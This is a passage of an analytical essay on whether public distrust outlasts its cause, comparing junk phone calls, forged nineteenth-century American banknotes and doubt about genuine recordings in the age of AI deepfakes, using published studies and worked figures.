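People in the imagined town still didn't answer their phones because honest callers had given up, leaving mostly junk calls. A dentist's receptionist who never gets through will start sending text messages, but a machine that dials thousands of numbers an hour will keep calling. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a similar process in the used-car market, where buyers' suspicion drives down prices, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

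This could produce hysteresis, as in the following example with invented figures. Suppose residents of a town answer calls from unknown numbers only if at least 30 per cent of those calls are honest. At first, a typical resident gets 40 honest and 60 junk calls a year from such numbers.

| Stage | Honest calls | Junk calls | Share honest | Do residents answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wave | 40 | 60 | 40% | Yes |
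| Junk calls surge | 40 | 160 | 20% | No |
| Most honest callers give up | 10 | 160 | 6% | No |
| Junk returns to its old level | 10 | 60 | 14% | No |
| Junk falls much further | 10 | 20 | 33% | Yes |

With 40 honest calls, residents keep answering until junk calls exceed 93. Once only 10 honest calls remain, they won't start answering again until junk calls fall to 23. Returning junk calls to their old level of 60 therefore isn't enough to get residents answering again, even though they used to answer at that level.

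Voice cloning could start the process even if the number of junk calls stayed the same. If answering the wrong call becomes more dangerous, residents will require a larger share of unknown calls to be honest before they answer. Suppose they now require half. The original mix of 40 honest and 60 junk calls falls short, so they stop answering and most honest callers give up. Even if the police then end voice cloning and residents go back to requiring 30 per cent, they still won't answer, because only 10 of the remaining 70 calls are honest.

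There are several ways out of this trap. Voicemail lets people easily check whether a call was worth taking, and in 2020 most of those who didn't answer said they checked their messages. Honest callers can also get their numbers into a resident's contacts, so that their calls no longer look suspicious. Junk callers need some people to answer in order to make money, so even they would eventually stop if nobody picked up.

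That last correction is likely to be weak because junk calls cost so little. Americans received 29.6 billion scam calls and texts in 2025 and lost $2 billion to them, according to *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026). That is about 7 cents per call or text, and a business that can survive on so little per attempt can tolerate many unanswered calls.

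The social harm from unanswered calls depends on who has no other way to reach people. Friends can send a message, and most people hardly miss calls from strangers. But a hospital calling from an unfamiliar extension, or a passer-by who has found someone's lost child, may have only a phone number. Moving to text messages doesn't avoid the fraud, since fraudsters already use them.

### Whether unwanted calls ever stopped

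To test for hysteresis, researchers would need a period when junk calls almost disappeared and people could have noticed. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls did fall for a while, from 5.0 million in the year to September 2021 to 2.1 million in the year to September 2024, according to the agency's *Do Not Call Data Book 2025* (2025). Robocall complaints fell by two-thirds. The timing fits the authentication rule, though phone companies were also blocking more calls over the same period.

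Complaints then rose to 2.6 million the following year. KSL's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* reports an increase of 36 per cent in Utah, compared with about 26 per cent nationally. The FTC describes unwanted calls as still about 48 per cent lower than in 2021, but that figure is based on complaints, which the agency does not verify. Part of the fall could be due to people no longer answering, because someone whose phone silences unknown numbers has less to complain about, however many people try to call.

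Robocall counts give no sign that the problem went away. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports a total equal to roughly 16 calls per American adult that month. YouMail sells protection against such calls, and its count overstates the nuisance because it includes wanted calls such as appointment reminders. Even so, the current volume of robocalls is a good reason to ignore unknown numbers.

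The cause of people not answering unknown callers is therefore still present, as it is in the factory towns that still face Chinese imports. A proper test might compare customers of a phone company that blocked nearly all junk calls with customers of one that didn't. If the first group still ignored unknown callers after a year or two, and people with their first phone soon did the same, the selection of callers would be a likelier explanation than fear of fraud.

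## Counterfeit banknotes in nineteenth-century America

Before the Civil War of 1861 to 1865, American shops and offices kept printed guides to the latest forged banknotes. By the early twentieth century, few forgeries remained and most people had stopped examining their money. But the government had replaced the old notes by then, so the country had not simply gone back to an earlier state. Junk calls have never become rare enough to show whether people would similarly start answering the phone again.

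### Money from fifteen hundred banks

Before the Civil War, the federal government minted coins but issued no paper money. Private banks printed their own notes and lent them to borrowers, who then spent them. Each note was a promise to pay gold or silver coin at the issuing bank's counter. *Accept No Imitations*, a 2004 essay in Commonplace by the historian Stephen Mihm, reports 1,562 banks in 1860 and more than ten thousand kinds of note. Every bank chose its own pictures, colours and sizes, and one design showed Santa Claus.

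Some forgers copied genuine notes, while others altered them to show a higher value or the name of a sounder bank. Few people knew what a distant bank's notes looked like, so a forger could also invent a design or even a bank.

Nobody knows how much of the money was forged. Mihm's essay repeats claims that fakes made up a tenth, a quarter or even half of all paper money. Early American Crime's *Counterfeiting in the Early United States*, a review of Mihm's book *A Nation of Counterfeiters* (2007), calls such figures probably exaggerated. In The E-Sylum's *Fred Reed on the Big Lie About Counterfeiting in the U.S* (2011), the banknote columnist Fred Reed traces the popular figure of one third to William P. Wood, the first head of the Secret Service. Reed accuses Wood, whose job was to suppress forgery, of inflating the problem he inherited to excuse his poor results.

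The more reliable figures count kinds of forgery. According to an 1862 estimate, there were 5,902 kinds, and only 100 of 1,300 banks had notes that had not been forged. Weber (2014), in *The Efficiency of Private E-Money-Like Systems*, found forgeries listed for 46 of New York City's 58 banks in a New York guide from January 1854. Forgers therefore copied the notes of most banks, but these counts don't measure how many forged notes circulated, because a forgery with ten copies in circulation counts the same as one with ten thousand.

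### Detectors, discounts and refusals

Printed guides called *counterfeit detectors* first appeared in 1826, and The Historic New Orleans Collection's *A Nation of Counterfeiters* reports more than eighty titles. They described known forgeries and gave the current price of each bank's genuine notes. An 1854 guide advised readers to refuse every five-dollar note of one Boston bank. Most detectors came out weekly, fortnightly or monthly, so a new forgery could circulate for some time before a shopkeeper read about it.

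Shopkeepers also took unfamiliar notes at a discount. Dillistin's *Bank Note Reporters and Counterfeit Detectors* quotes an English traveller who tried to buy a pair of gloves for half a dollar in Washington in the late 1810s. The shopkeeper would take a Philadelphia dollar only at a 2.5 per cent discount, but he accepted a Baltimore dollar in full because Baltimore was a hundred miles nearer. He cut the Baltimore note in half with scissors to make change.

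Discounts on banknotes largely reflected the cost of taking a note back to its bank, but also the risk that the bank would fail. Up to 407 of the 2,384 banks in Weber's records failed at noteholders' expense. *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Note Markets* (Gorton, 1996) found that new banks' notes sold at larger discounts than those of similar banks with a track record. But the published discounts applied to genuine notes, so they are a poor measure of how much people feared forgery.

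The simplest defence was to refuse unfamiliar notes. George Selgin, an economist who favours private currencies, argues in an article for the Cato Institute that ordinary people accepted only notes issued by banks they knew, most of them local. *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes* (Bodenhorn, 2023) provides evidence that this was usually easy. Bodenhorn used 1842 reports from 17 Pennsylvania banks, along with other records, to see whose notes each bank held. Most notes stayed within about 50 miles of the bank that issued them. In Philadelphia, the median discount on notes from banks 50 miles away was zero.

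Shopkeepers' familiarity with local banknotes may also explain why counterfeits didn't drive out genuine ones. A shopkeeper could refuse a strange note and still accept one from the bank down the road, so sound banks had reason to keep issuing notes. Junk calls, by contrast, can drive out honest callers because people who can't tell unknown numbers apart ignore them all.

People could also pass a forgery on. If one note in ten were forged, and nine in ten people who received a forgery managed to spend it, only one payment in a hundred would leave somebody with a loss. In BackStory's *Segment from Bridge for Sale*, Mihm says that a forgery usually ended up with whoever knew least about money. Most people convicted of passing forgeries were poor, and many were immigrants, some of whom couldn't read.

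### Replacing the notes

The federal government needed money to pay its armies during the Civil War, which gave it a reason to take over the currency. In 1862 it began issuing its own notes, called *greenbacks*, which holders could not exchange for gold. Laws passed in 1863 and 1864 also let banks get federal charters and issue *national bank notes* if they bought government bonds to back them.

*The Efficiency of Private E-Money-Like Systems* (Weber, 2015) describes how the new national bank notes worked. Notes of the same value shared a basic design and differed only in the bank's name. A federal official had the printing plates engraved, and forgers faced five to fifteen years of hard labour. The Treasury paid holders in full if a bank failed. Every national bank had to accept the others' notes at face value from anyone who owed it money, and the government accepted them for most taxes.

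Only 169 state-chartered banks converted in the nine months after the first law passed, according to the free-market research institute AIER. In March 1865 Congress put a 10 per cent tax on state banks' notes, starting the following year. By December, 922 banks had converted, and the tax soon drove the old notes out of use.

Selgin (2000), in *The Suppression of State Banknotes*, doubts that the public gained from this. He asks why it took a punitive tax to get rid of the old notes if they were so bad. He calculates that somebody who bought all $155 million of the Northern states' notes at face value in October 1863 and sold them in New York would have lost less than 1 per cent. Railways, better arrangements for returning notes and the closure of the worst banks had already shrunk the discounts.

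His figures are good evidence that distance and bank failures had become minor problems by 1863. They are much weaker evidence about forgery, because the prices were for genuine notes. The banks' reluctance to convert is also weak evidence of what the public wanted. If only one of 1,500 banks adopts a standard design, a shopkeeper still has almost as many designs to learn, so most of the benefit comes only when nearly all the banks have switched. This is a form of strategic complementarity, and the tax got the banks to switch at about the same time.

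### How far forgery fell

Forgers turned to the new money at once. WETA's *When the Secret Service Was Only Interested in Money* (2020) quotes a newspaper report from September 1865 about the many forgeries of the government's own small notes. The Treasury had set up the Secret Service that summer to fight forgery, and the agency arrested more than 200 people in its first year. Even so, forgers' networks had spread nationwide by the end of the decade. Johnson's *Illegal Tender* credits the Secret Service with eliminating forgery as a major urban crime, though this took about forty years.

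Forgery of national bank notes may have fallen sooner. In an 1873 letter, a Boston cashier who was also secretary of a bankers' anti-forgery association estimated that his bank had seen no more than $250 in forged notes of other banks over the past year. Weber relies on this letter for his view that the problem was small. But the letter describes only one bank, and the official responsible for the notes published it in his annual report.

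A government survey in 1911 found that 0.001 per cent of paper money was forged, according to Early American Crime. The share had fallen by a factor of 10,000 if 10 per cent of the money was forged in 1860, or by a factor of 1,000 if only 1 per cent was. The size of the decline is very uncertain, but there is little doubt that it was enormous.

The detectors disappeared much faster than the forgers. Dillistin (1943), in *Bank Note Reports and Counterfeit Detectors, 1826-1866*, ends his list of them soon after the tax took effect in 1866. They had lost most of their purpose, because the thousands of notes they described were leaving circulation. (His list covers the era of state banknotes, so it would not necessarily include later guides to forged federal money.)

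In 1898 a speaker quoted in *Bankers' Magazine* told his audience that many of them could easily remember when every business had a counterfeit detector hanging on the wall. If people who had spent years checking notes had dropped the habit, the experience had done them no lasting harm. One speech to a business audience can't establish that, and a labourer who had once lost a week's wages to a forged note might have stayed more careful.

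### Distrust that had nothing to do with forgery

Some people distrusted the new money even when they knew it was genuine. Greenbacks were worth less than gold throughout the war and for years afterwards, and on the West Coast many people accepted them only at a discount. *Circulating Medium During Civil War* describes people who were used to handling only coin and very reluctant to give it up. Businessmen there looked for ways to stop debtors from paying them in greenbacks. Their distrust was reasonable because nobody could exchange greenbacks for gold at face value, and it ended in January 1879, when the government began to make that exchange.

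National bank notes had a smaller problem, which was that a bank had to accept other banks' notes from its borrowers but not from its depositors. Early in 1874, a New York bank president testified that the city's banks sometimes refused them. That June, Congress let banks exchange one another's notes for greenbacks at the Treasury, with the issuing bank paying for sorting and transport. Economic historians generally agree that national bank notes passed at face value everywhere from then on. According to Selgin and White (2011), in *Monetary Reform and the Redemption of National Bank Notes, 1863–1913*, later critics complained that there were too few notes when demand was high and too many when it was low.

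### Why people stopped checking

Most of the defences ended at about the time that the reason for them did.

| Reason to doubt a note | Usual defence | What removed the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its bank was far away | Discount | Railways and better clearing by 1863, then exchange at the Treasury from 1874 |
| Its bank might fail | Discount or refusal | Federal guarantee of national bank notes |
| It might be forged | Detector or refusal | Standard designs by 1866, then decades of police work |
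| Nobody would exchange it for gold at face value | Preference for coin | Exchange for gold from 1879 |

There is little sign that distrust of banknotes outlasted the counterfeiting, which is somewhat surprising. A note is useful only if the next person will take it, so widespread refusal could in principle have sustained itself long after the forgers were in prison. One safeguard was that the government accepted national bank notes for most taxes and every national bank accepted them for debts, so people could count on being able to use them even if their neighbours refused them.

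The standard designs probably did the most to end routine checking of notes. A shopkeeper could learn what a handful of notes looked like, but not ten thousand. Critics at the time pointed out that standard designs also help forgers, who can sell copies of a single note across the country. Mihm adds that the most dangerous forgery reproduces a safeguard people believe nobody can copy. Scam calls with a valid digital signature pose a similar problem. Police therefore had to protect the new designs from forgers.

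The issuer's interest in its reputation is a less convincing explanation on its own, because private banks also had reputations to protect and paid for watermarks, special inks and elaborate engraving. Banks in Boston's Suffolk system, which accepted one another's notes at face value from the 1820s, had made New England's money about as trusted as any in the country. Selgin says forgers imitated New England notes because of this trust. A bank that paid to catch a forger also protected hundreds of competitors who had paid nothing. The federal government had more reason to act, since its own credit backed all the notes, and it could pursue forgers across state lines.

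Checking notes also became less work for the people who used them. The Treasury took on the risk that a bank would fail, and the issuing banks paid to return and sort their notes. Neither arrangement compensated a shopkeeper who accepted a forgery, and shopkeepers still bear that loss today. Shopkeepers at the time could relax because forgeries had become rare and easier to spot.

The habit has not returned, even though forgery never quite stopped. *Estimating the volume of counterfeit U.S. currency in circulation worldwide*, which uses data from the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service, puts the modern rate at about one forged note, or fewer, per 10,000 genuine ones. That could be up to ten times the 1911 rate, yet Mihm finds that many Americans struggle to remember whose face is on which note.

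The reforms came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. It is also impossible to know whether Americans would have stopped checking the old notes if the police had caught the forgers and left the 1,500 banks alone. Canada shows that people can trust private notes. Its banks had branches across the country, and by the mid-1890s their notes passed at face value everywhere. Forgers were active there too, but FEE, another free-market group, finds no record that they seriously threatened the banks. Canadians therefore never had to recover from a wave of forgery as large as the American one.

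## Synthetic media and doubt about genuine recordings

AI programs can now produce *deepfakes*, realistic speech, photographs or video of things that never happened. Most people have no reliable way to check a clip that reaches them on a phone, because recordings have no standard design like the uniform banknotes that spared American shopkeepers most of the work of checking their money. Reported losses to cloned voices are still a tiny part of all fraud losses. A wider harm could follow if people stop believing genuine recordings, since courts, newspapers and families use them to settle what somebody said or did.

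### The same listening game, five years apart

Müller and Choong (2026) argue in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* that doubt about genuine recordings is already growing. They ran an online game in which players heard one English clip at a time, replayed it as often as they liked, and judged whether it was real or fake. About half the clips were genuine, and the game revealed the answer after each guess. The 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments, and the fakes came from 138 speech programs. Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) had run nearly the same game for *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, with 472 players and 13 programs.

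Players in 2026 correctly identified 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9 per cent in 2021. But they correctly identified only 64.1 per cent of the genuine clips, down from 72.7 per cent. Müller and Choong call this a "skepticism shift". In their view, people hear the flaws in synthetic speech about as well as before but have become more suspicious of all speech.

### Separating ability from suspicion

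Accuracy on fakes is a poor measure of how well people hear the difference between fake and genuine clips, because a player who called every clip fake would catch every fake without listening. *Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. The theory assumes that every clip gives the listener some impression of how artificial it sounds. Fakes sound more artificial on average, but the ranges overlap because some genuine clips sound odd and some fakes sound natural. The listener picks a cut-off and answers "fake" to anything that sounds more artificial than that.

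Her ability, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average fake and the average genuine clip. Her bias, c, is the distance from the halfway point between those averages to her cut-off, and it is negative if she leans towards answering "fake". If impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of clip, then

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of genuine clips called fake)

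c = −½ × [z(share of fakes called fake) + z(share of genuine clips called fake)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In 2021, players labelled 72.9 per cent of fake clips and 27.3 per cent of genuine clips as fake, which gives a d′ of 0.61 + 0.60 = 1.21 and a bias of almost zero. In 2026, the shares were 71.2 and 35.9 per cent, which gives a d′ of 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92 and a bias of −0.10.

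The last two rows of the table show what would have happened if only one of the two had changed.

| | Fakes called fake | Genuine clips called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 2026 | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Only ability changes | 67.8% | 67.6% | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Only bias changes | 76.0% | 69.4% | 1.21 | −0.10 |

Players' accuracy on genuine clips fell by 8.6 points. Their reduced ability to tell real speech from fake would by itself have lowered it by about 5 points. It would also have lowered their accuracy on fakes by about 5 points, but they had become more willing to answer "fake", which offset most of that loss. Accuracy on fakes alone therefore understates the decline in their ability.

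Better fakes are the obvious reason. Players caught 74.9 per cent of the fakes from older kinds of program but only 61.3 per cent of those from commercial services. With the same genuine clips used for comparison, d′, a measure of how well players told fake from genuine, was 1.03 for the older programs and 0.65 for the commercial services.

Genuine speech can come under more suspicion even when c changes little. If players had kept the same cut-off as the fakes improved, they would have missed more fakes but doubted no more genuine clips than before. They evidently moved it to a little beyond the new halfway point, which is roughly the best place for it if half the clips are fake and a player minds both kinds of mistake equally. This makes genuine recordings less credible, but the doubt is a response to the quality of the fakes and should fade if the fakes disappear and people can see that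 they have.

### Different clips and different players

The two games also used different genuine recordings. The 2021 recordings all came from ASVspoof 2019, a collection that researchers use to test detection software. The 2026 recordings came from a newer ASVspoof collection, LJSpeech (one woman reading aloud) and In-The-Wild (clips of public figures found online). If the newer clips sound stranger, accuracy would have fallen without anybody becoming more suspicious.

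People could easily mistake a genuine recording for a fake. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed Americans a genuine educational video, and those who saw it with a faint ghost image laid over it found the message less credible. A poor recording of a politician might arouse suspicion in the same way. LJSpeech, a set of recordings of a real woman, could mislead players for a different reason. Developers often train speech programs on it, so players may have learned to associate her voice with fakes.

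Müller and Choong do not discuss the change of clips among their study's limitations, but their published data identify the source of every genuine clip, so anyone can check whether the doubt is concentrated in one collection. A better test would be to play the 2021 clips to new listeners, because any increase in doubt about the same recordings would have to come from the listeners.

The performance of detection software doesn't help here. Müller and Choong point out that a program playing alongside the humans was right about 95 per cent of the time in both years. But the 2021 program did so by using differences in the silences at the start and end of clips. Once Müller and colleagues trimmed the silences, the software did about as well as people.

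Players in 2026 also had less practice, averaging 20 rounds each compared with 32 in 2021. The later study included anyone who had played five rounds, while the earlier one required ten. Practice matters because the game reveals the answers. In 2021, accuracy among people who played at least 20 rounds rose from 67 per cent in their first ten to about 80 per cent. In 2026, accuracy was also 67 per cent in the first five rounds, but only 71 per cent among those who had played more than 15. Beginners therefore did about equally well in both years, and much of the difference came from how much people improved.

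Everyday listening is also different because few of the voices people hear are fake. If one voice message in a thousand were fake, someone who judged messages as the 2026 players judged clips would doubt about 359 genuine messages for every 1,000 received, and would miss the fake more than a quarter of the time. That much doubt would make it very hard to keep in touch with friends by voice message. The game measures how people answer when they are looking for fakes, and they may be much more trusting when they are not.

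### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a guilty person gets from calling genuine evidence fake. A minister recorded taking a bribe can say that a computer made the recording, and this excuse becomes more believable as the public learns that computers can make convincing fakes.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023) tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as false. In five experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults real scandals in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing, followed by an invented response from the politician. In some versions he said there was too much false information for anyone to know what was true, and in others he accused his opponents of making the story up. When participants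 had only read about the scandal, either claim won him more support than silence or an apology, among supporters of both parties.

The effect largely disappeared when participants watched a video of the politician saying the words. The false claims did not reduce general trust in the media. *Cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of the research, adds that fact-checking eliminated the politician's gain in another experiment.

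Video may no longer offer the same protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, ran an experiment in early 2024 with 182 German speakers, most of them students. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with a suggestion that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1, compared with about 3.0 for both among those who read an apology. The claim also made people more likely to think the video was manipulated.

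This result contradicts the earlier one less directly than it seems to. Schiff and colleagues compared falsely calling a video fake with staying silent, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologizing, which amounts to admitting drunkenness at work. The false claim raised the leadership rating by 1.22 points relative to the apology, but only about 0.20 of that came through the belief that the video was fake. Much of the rest may be because confessing lowered the rating. The German participants also did not know the politicians, so they had no other reason to believe or disbelieve them.

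The liar's dividend could in principle reinforce itself. If false claims that genuine recordings are fake make people doubt recordings in general, later claims will be easier to believe, and more people will make them. Neither team found that a false claim reduced trust in the media, but a single claim in an experiment might be too little to show an effect that years of them could have. Frequent use could instead make the excuse less believable.

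### A general whom people believed to be dead

Sudan has had few deepfakes but many accusations of them. War broke out there in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by a general known as Hemedti. Early in the war, army supporters spread a story that he was dead. When videos of him appeared, they said the videos were made with AI, or showed a twin or a humanoid robot. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation. Of 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing of his death, 52.6 per cent believed the video was real, and the rest disbelieved it or were unsure.

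Sudanese people did not accept every such excuse. In July 2023 a politician claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two other men, but the recording was genuine. Mohamed analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under his statement and found that 91.4 per cent rejected his claim and 1.9 per cent accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate several people talking over each other in local slang. Others said the recording was what they would expect of him.

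People also rejected a fake recording without showing much skill at detecting it. In March 2024 an Israeli presenter posted an AI-generated recording in which the head of the army appeared to order attacks on civilians. Among 106 popular comments, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons concerned AI, and the most common was distrust of the presenter. Some commenters thought the voice was real and defended the orders.

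Mohamed concludes that people mostly judged recordings by whether they fitted their political views. Hemedti's enemies wanted him dead, and AI gave them a reason to dismiss evidence that he was alive. The same excuse did not help the politician, because he had few friends. If that is right, removing the technology would do little to increase trust in such footage while the war continues, because people could still claim that it showed the twin.

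This evidence is fairly weak. The most-liked comments on a social network come from its most vocal users, and a comment that attacks the speaker may not show whether its writer thinks the recording is genuine. The Hemedti survey has no baseline from before AI fakes existed, and people have long refused to believe reports that famous men had died or survived. The survey still shows that a large share of an audience can doubt genuine video in a country where fakes are rare.

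### Newspaper readers who failed a quiz

Reminders of fakes may instead send people back to sources they already trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026) with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, one of Germany's largest newspapers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two short picture quizzes. Half had to pick out AI-generated photographs and got 28 per cent of the answers right, while the other half had to say where photographs had been taken and got 88 per cent right.

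The AI quiz made readers considerably more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. It also very slightly reduced their trust in every news source the researchers asked about. Across all sources, trust fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, though an earlier version of the paper by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) gives 0.1. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the newspaper that had set the quiz, fell by 0.02 from about 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

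Yet readers who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site about 2.5 per cent more often over the next three days. After five months they were also about 1 percentage point more likely to have kept their subscriptions, which meant roughly a third fewer cancellations.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers want accurate news. Fakes make every source less accurate, but a newspaper that checks its pictures loses less accuracy than the others. Suppose a careful newspaper's reports are wrong 2 per cent of the time and a careless site's 10 per cent, and fakes raise these figures to 4 and 20 per cent. Readers are right to trust the newspaper a little less, but it is now more valuable to them because the alternative has worsened more. Financial advisers who knew their clients well kept more of their business after the Madoff fraud, perhaps for a similar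 reason.

This works only for people who already have a source they trust. Frequent readers accounted for the extra visits, and the quiz had no effect on how often occasional readers came back. Subscribers to a respected newspaper are probably easier to reassure than people who get their news from strangers' posts. Taking a four-minute quiz is also a much milder experience than seeing convincing fakes for months.

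### Training people to spot fakes

Public campaigns often teach people the signs of a fake, which could make them suspicious of everything. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five kinds of brief training on 1,200 Americans. One group read tips, such as looking for missing fingers and impossible shadows, and another saw the same tips with example pictures. Other groups played a game, practised on ten images with feedback, or read how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake.

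Without training, people recognised 61.3 per cent of the fakes. Written tips raised this to 68.8 per cent and illustrated tips to 74.3 per cent, while the other methods made no clear difference. Geissler and colleagues report that none of the training made people more sceptical of real images, since the differences from the untrained group were not statistically significant.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than their data support. People recognised 84.0 per cent of real images without training and 80.0 per cent after seeing the illustrated tips. The researchers set out to show that any loss was smaller than 5 percentage points, but the test was inconclusive. The tips' true effect could have been anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9.

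Signal detection measures calculated from the group averages suggest that illustrated tips helped people tell real images from fake ones, raising d′ from 1.28 to 1.49. The tips also made people more inclined to answer "fake", lowering c from 0.35 to 0.09, a larger shift than the one between the two listening games. This was not necessarily harmful, because untrained people had been too ready to accept images as real, and the tips brought them close to neutral.

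The illustrated tips did better in a second experiment with 600 people, raising recognition of fakes from 68.5 to 81.1 per cent and leaving recognition of real images unchanged at about 83 per cent. The game, however, lowered recognition of real images from 83.3 to 74.8 per cent. A campaign can therefore teach people to spot fakes with little or no loss in their recognition of real images, but some methods do reduce it, and organisers should test for this before the methods reach millions of people.

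### Labels and signatures

Viewers of a labeled image or recording don't have to work out for themselves that AI produced it. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) describes an experiment with fabricated videos of Joe Biden, including one in which he appeared to say that politicians sometimes have to lie to get elected. As the title indicates, labels helped most with viewers who disliked him, who presumably had the most reason to want the videos to be true.

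A *provenance record* works from the other side. A camera or publisher attaches a digital signature to a genuine recording, which shows where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Signatures protect the recordings that carry them, but they can make the rest look worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability, namely the chance that a recording with no label or signature is fake. By Bayes' rule this is

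F(1 − s) / [F(1 − s) + G(1 − f)]

where F is the number of fakes and G the number of unsigned genuine recordings. A detector labels a share s of the fakes and, by mistake, a share f of the genuine ones.

In a hypothetical set of 950 genuine recordings and 50 fakes, a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the genuine recordings as fake.

| Situation | Unmarked genuine recordings | Unmarked fakes | Chance that an unmarked recording is fake |
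|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or signatures | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Labels only | 902 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Labels, and 90% of genuine recordings signed | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| Labels, and 99% of genuine recordings signed | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| The same, after the number of fakes falls to 5 | 9 | 0.5 | 5% |

Labelling synthetic media makes unlabelled recordings more believable, whereas signing genuine recordings makes unsigned ones less believable. If almost every genuine recording carried a signature, a politician caught on an unsigned one could plausibly deny it. That gives people with modern equipment a good reason to sign, but it would also make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings from a bystander who films a beating with an old phone, or a source who would be in danger if a recording could be traced. Uniform banknotes avoided this problem because a tax drove the old notes out of use, but nobody can withdraw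 the unsigned recordings that already exist.

Signatures can also give people false confidence in a recording. As with signed phone calls, a signature shows where the recording came from but not whether it is misleading, so a signed video may still show a staged event.

The last row of the table suggests that this kind of doubt need not outlast the fakes. When fakes become rare, even an unsigned recording is probably genuine. But viewers who are used to ignoring everything unsigned could be caught in a learning trap and never notice the change.

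### Whether doubt fades when the fakes stop

None of these studies tests whether people keep doubting recordings after fakes stop circulating, because that hasn't happened anywhere. The two listening games took place while fakes were becoming better and more common. A few experiments follow people after they have seen fakes or had training, but usually only for days or weeks.

PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment that lasted less than a week and involved more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. Geissler and colleagues tested people again after two weeks. The benefit of training was no longer statistically significant in their main study, although the illustrated tips still helped in the second one. If lessons about fakes wear off that fast, the suspicion they cause may too, but recognition of real images had changed too little to begin with to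 tell.

The German newspaper experiment covers the longest period. The extra visits shrank by more than half within three weeks. In February 2026, almost a year after the quiz, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample and found no effect on worry about misinformation or on trust. This is consistent with a brief alarm, but the survey does not track the same readers over time. Average trust in the newspaper was also 2.997 out of 3, which left almost no room for a difference to appear.

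*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) registers a larger trial at the same newspaper, with about 150,000 subscribers. The trial's main outcomes are visits and subscriptions, so it will measure readers' behavior more than their beliefs.

The listening game could be used to test for a learning trap directly and at little cost. After 50 rounds, researchers could stop playing fakes to some players without telling them, and count how many genuine clips those players still called fake. Half of these players would continue to see the answers and half would not. If doubt faded only among those who saw the answers, a learning trap would be the likely reason it persisted in the others. Outside the game, people who dismiss a genuine recording seldom learn that they were wrong, so their doubt could last much longer than it does among players who are corrected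 every few seconds.

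## Why some shocks lasted and others faded

No wave of AI fakes has yet ended, so older shocks are the best guide to how people behave once a danger has passed.

| Shock | Did it end? | What persisted | For how long | Kind that fits best | What reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack markets, United States, 1980s and 1990s | Mostly | Murders of young Black men, relative to older men | At least 17 years | Self-reinforcing equilibrium with a durable stock of guns, though other causes are possible | Less demand for guns in the 1990s; the recent fall is unexplained |
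| Unrest and gun buying, United States, 2020–21 | Yes | The guns, and for a time a high murder rate | Murder rate, about four years | Durable stock (guns), slow decay (murder) | Unclear |
| Looted armouries, Albania, 1997 | Yes | The guns, and for a time a high murder rate | Murder rate, about four years; guns, over 20 | Durable stock (guns), slow decay (murder) | Probably the return of order; some guns also left the country |
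| Recession, Russia, 2009 | Yes | Lower trust, by one measure | Perhaps five years | Slow decay or scarring | Partial recovery, cause unclear |
| Chinese imports, United States, 2000s | No | Joblessness in factory towns | At least nine years | Continuing cause, with scarring of workers | New service jobs, mostly for newcomers |
| Madoff fraud, United States, 2008 | Yes | Savings withdrawn from honest advisers | At least four years | Slow decay | Nothing by 2012 |
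| Forged banknotes, United States, before 1865 | Nearly | Very little | – | None | Standard notes and police work |
| Junk phone calls, United States | No | Ignoring unknown callers | Many years | Continuing cause | Nothing yet |

The best predictor of whether a harm lasted is whether its cause lasted. Chinese imports and junk calls have continued, and so has the harm from them. Killings in Albania, and in the United States after 2020, fell back within a few years of the crisis. Three harms outlasted, or may have outlasted, a cause that had ended, but researchers followed Madoff's neighbours for only four years, and the Russian result depends on one unusual survey. Only crack left a harm that may have sustained itself for a generation, and the evidence of a tipping threshold is weak even in that case.

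### Five possible explanations

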